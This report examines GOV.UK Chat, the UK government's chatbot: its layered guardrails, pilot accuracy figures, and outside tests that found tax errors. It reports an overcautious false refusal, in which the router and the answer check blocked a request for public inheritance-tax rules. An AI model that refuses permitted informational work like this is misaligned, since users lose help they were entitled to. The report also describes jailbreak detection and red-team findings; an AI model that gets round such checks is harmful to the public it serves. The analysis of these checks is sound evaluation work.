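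Before the parent sees the answer, another model call checks it against a numbered list of rules and returns either an approval or the numbers of the rules the answer broke. The documentation's examples of excluded content are personal data, advice on anything illegal, and political rhetoric. DSIT's record also lists tone, quality and advice in general, but the full list is private. None of the published descriptions mentions comparing each claim with the retrieved passages, so this check might block an answer that sounds like professional advice but approve a calm, well-written one that gives the wrong income limit.

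The developers added the answer check in 2024 after a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a system misbehave, found problems that the developers "didn't believe we could resolve with prompt engineering", according to *Output guardrails*. The check itself relies partly on a prompt, which covers all the rules in a single call to GPT-4o. The developers considered a separate model call for each rule but chose a single call to save time and money, although one complicated prompt might fail more often.

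| Step | What does the work |
|---|---|
| Reject personal data | Software that matches patterns |
| Detect jailbreaks | A prompted model that judges the question |
| Choose a response type | A prompted model, limited to fixed options |
| Find guidance | An embedding model and search software |
| Write the answer | A prompted model |
| Check the answer | A prompted model that judges the writer's output |

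Four of the six steps depend on a prompted model, so prompt wording matters throughout the system. DSIT's record lists only Claude Sonnet 4 as the model for the language tasks in the app pilot. If the same model wrote and checked the answers, it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

### What the pilots measured

The web pilot had 10,136 users, who asked 23,838 questions, and the app pilot had 641 users, who asked 2,670 questions over four weeks. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. The chatbot answered 88% of in-scope questions and took 10.7 seconds on average.

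Subject experts and automated tools grade the answers and count one as "accurate" only if it meets all the standards of published government content. An answer that correctly covers two parts of a question but omits the third fails, and the team says this often happened. The Open Data Institute gave such answers partial credit, so its score isn't comparable with this one. The team hasn't published how many of the failed answers were false and how many were only incomplete.

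The team reviewed 1,084 question-answer pairs from the web pilot and the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the app pilot. If the 90% comes from the app sample, it could be off by about two percentage points by chance. Inconsistent grading could matter more, and the team doesn't report how often its graders agreed. It is unclear whether the 1,338 were a sample or all the in-scope questions. If they were all of them, half of what people typed into the chatbot was out of scope.

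A user needs the chatbot to answer at all, and then to answer accurately. If the 90% applies only to the questions it answered, the share of in-scope questions that get an accurate answer is

$$0.88\times 0.90\approx 0.79$$

Out of 100 such questions, about 79 would get an accurate answer, 9 an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 no answer. This assumes the 90% covers only the questions that were answered, which the team doesn't state.

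The 12 unanswered questions may have failed at different steps. The search may have found no suitable guidance for some. But a legitimate question also has to get past the jailbreak check, the router and the answer check. If each wrongly stopped 4% of the legitimate questions that reached it, about 88% would get through all three ($0.96^3$).

The team counted 508 jailbreak attempts during the pilots and says its guardrails stopped every one, but the count includes only the attempts the team recognised. Even if it recognised them all, the true success rate for jailbreaks could be as high as about 0.6%. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat understanding and addressing jailbreaking in our generative AI experiment* (2024) acknowledged that internal testers had jailbroken an earlier version. According to DSIT's record, outside testers found the later chatbot resilient but said nobody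 could guarantee that every attempt would fail.

The results on user satisfaction can't show whether people came to value the chatbot more as its accuracy improved. In the app pilot, 64% of people surveyed were satisfied with the chatbot and 73% found it useful, compared with nearly 70% who found the 2023 prototype useful. The pilot survey had only 45 responses, so the 73% figure could be off by about 13 points in either direction.

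The chatbot handled more than 15,000 questions from over 7,800 people in the weeks after its quiet release in March. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) says performance matched that of the recent pilot, but gives no new sample size or score. The agency's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), published in August, covers the app's warnings and layout and contains no accuracy figure. The agency doesn't appear to have published one since.

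### What raised accuracy from 76% to 90%?

The team credits both its data scientists' work and advances in the underlying models. The web pilot used OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*, and the app pilot used Claude Sonnet 4. During development, the team also changed how it split and ranked the guidance, added the router, and rewrote the system prompt to include step-by-step reasoning and structured data. It says the changes to how the chatbot writes answers "significantly improved" accuracy, but gives no figure for those changes.

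The same overall rise could have very different causes. Suppose the original search found the right guidance for 80% of questions and the model answered 95% of those accurately. The chatbot would be accurate 76% of the time. If the search improved to 95% and the model stayed the same, accuracy would rise to 90%. But the original search might instead have found the right guidance 95% of the time, with a model that used it correctly in 80% of cases. That also gives 76%, and a better model alone could then raise it to 90%. (All the rates for search and model are invented.)

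The questions probably changed too. The web pilot was for business users, who reached the chatbot from 30 business support pages, while people in the app pilot could ask about anything on gov.uk. If the earliest benchmark had harder questions than the latest one, part of the rise doesn't reflect improvements to the system.

To separate the causes, the team could run the same questions through versions of the system that differ in only one part, such as the old model with the new search, or the current system without its router. It may already have such results, because it says it measured every change against test questions with ideal answers, but it hasn't published them. Other operators therefore can't tell from GOV.UK Chat which of these controls are worth paying for.

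### Outside tests

In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which provides tax guidance for people on low incomes, asked the chatbot a series of common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of the answers, one of which was good. The chatbot explained that £5,000 of bank interest is below the £10,000 of savings income at which a person must register for a tax return, and added that other factors might still require one.

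In another answer, the chatbot wrongly said that giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax. The rules generally treat a gift as a disposal at market value, so tax may be due.

In the remaining question, an imaginary pensioner with a £33,000 pension asked whether to repay a heating payment. The reply began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is true if the pension is the person's only income, but the £35,000 limit applies to total taxable income, so someone who also had enough rental income or savings interest would have to repay. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold, but a reader might stop after the first sentence. New York's chatbot also tended to give the answer before the conditions.

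LITRG found lower accuracy than the official 90%, but it didn't publish its score or the number of questions it asked, and it says its sample was much smaller. A few bad answers don't contradict the official figure. Someone who asked a 90%-accurate chatbot 20 questions would have about a 61% chance of getting at least two bad answers.

Accuracy on tax could also be well below the average for all topics. For example, the chatbot could get 90% of all questions right but only 75% of tax questions, if tax made up 30% of the total and it got about 96% of the others right. (These figures are invented too.) The government has published no breakdown by topic, although tax is among the subjects people ask about most.

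Ruby Flanagan, a writer at the consumer organisation Which?, tested the chatbot on three subjects that the organisation's readers often raise. Three subjects are too few to establish an error rate, but the replies give some idea of which control stopped a question. Flanagan asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. The chatbot first replied that it couldn't give advice or couldn't answer, which was probably the router's decision. On the third attempt, it said instead that its response hadn't met the content guidelines and might be unclear, misleading or professional advice. Evidently, the chatbot had written an answer that time and the answer check had blocked it. Rewording the question didn't get her an answer.

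The team may have seen this refusal as correct, since the chatbot must not give tax advice. But gov.uk has public pages about gifts and exemptions that reduce inheritance tax, and summarising those rules would have been giving information rather than advice. A user who only wanted the rules would see this as a false refusal.

The chatbot answered Flanagan's question about rental income with the right allowance, reporting limits and registration deadline. It didn't mention that landlords must choose between the £1,000 allowance and their actual expenses, or that Making Tax Digital, a new system of digital tax records, might apply to them. When she asked about Making Tax Digital directly, the chatbot explained it in detail, so the information was in its collection. Either the search hadn't retrieved it for the rental question or the model had left it out.

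The most discussed error concerned childcare. Dan Neidle, a tax expert and former tax lawyer, criticised the chatbot's tax answers in The Times. Bearing & Course Advisory's *The model is not the service* (2026) recounts an exchange from that report in which the chatbot was asked what would happen to someone's tax-free childcare if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. The chatbot reportedly replied that they would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting them at that level.

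A parent does lose eligibility if their expected adjusted net income is over £100,000. The chatbot's conclusion could still be right, because exactly £100,000 isn't over the limit, but the parent wouldn't know that one more pound would end their eligibility. Adjusted net income also includes taxable income other than pay, such as rent, and subtracts some pension contributions, so the chatbot couldn't have given a definite answer without asking about them.

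National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot* quotes Neidle calling the answers "misleading" and reports that the department replied that they were appropriate. If the account of the exchange is accurate, the answer should fail the Government Digital Service's test, because it left out a threshold that appears in published guidance.

The question contained nothing that the checks before the search were meant to stop. The router could have made the chatbot ask whether £99,000 was the parent's salary or their adjusted net income. The answer check looks for things like advice and improper language, and the reply may have contained neither. Even a check comparing every claim with the passages would probably have needed the one about the limit, which the search may have missed.

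Ian Murray, then the minister responsible, told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". The government hasn't published a test in which helpline staff and the chatbot answered the same questions. Bearing & Course Advisory adds that staff can ask about a caller's circumstances or pass the call to a specialist, so a score for written answers leaves out part of what a helpline does.

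Users bear most of the risk of an error. Which? says that people who act on a wrong answer still owe the correct tax and may have to pay a penalty. HMRC may be bound by its incorrect advice only if relying on it was reasonable and enforcing the law would be unfair enough to count as an abuse of power. Which? thinks a claim that HMRC is bound is unlikely to succeed, because the app repeatedly tells users to check the linked guidance. A similar argument failed in the Air Canada case, where the airline said the customer could have checked another page.

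### What the team had to trade

During the web pilot, some people worded their questions in ways the chatbot couldn't answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer. The team then let the chatbot ask clarifying questions. This can turn a refusal into an answer, but the user has to write another message and wait for a second reply. At the average speed, two replies take more than 21 seconds.

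The chatbot also gives partial answers when gov.uk doesn't fully cover a question. These answers point people to the nearest guidance, but they can lower the official accuracy score, because incomplete answers count as inaccurate. Of the 100 in-scope questions above, the chatbot answered 88, about 79 of them accurately. If it had also given partial answers to five of the 12 questions it refused, it would have answered 93. If all five were marked inaccurate, its accuracy would have dropped from about 90% to 85%, but no user would have been worse off as long as the partial answers clearly stated what was missing.

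Alaska's court corrected answers to particular questions. The GOV.UK Chat team rules this out because its chatbot covers too many subjects, so every change has to work across the whole collection. GOV.UK Chat also has no translation feature because, according to Which?, the government can't yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate. Leaving translation out avoids the kind of errors New York's chatbot made in other languages, but people who read little English can't use GOV.UK Chat.

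Keeping earlier messages lets people ask follow-up questions, but old messages can interfere with new ones. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official user guide, recommends clearing the conversation before changing the subject and says this makes answers more accurate. The user then loses access to the earlier answers.

Speed is the hardest of these problems. The team found that the newest models were more powerful but slower, and prioritised accuracy. In a study with 144 participants, satisfaction rose when the researchers simulated faster replies. People also liked streaming, which shows the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest.

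The team is considering streaming but says it would have to redesign some of its guardrails, because the current check works on complete answers. The team could check each sentence as the model finishes it, but a sentence that is acceptable by itself can mislead without the condition that should follow. The pensioner might read "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment" and close the app before the next sentence appeared.
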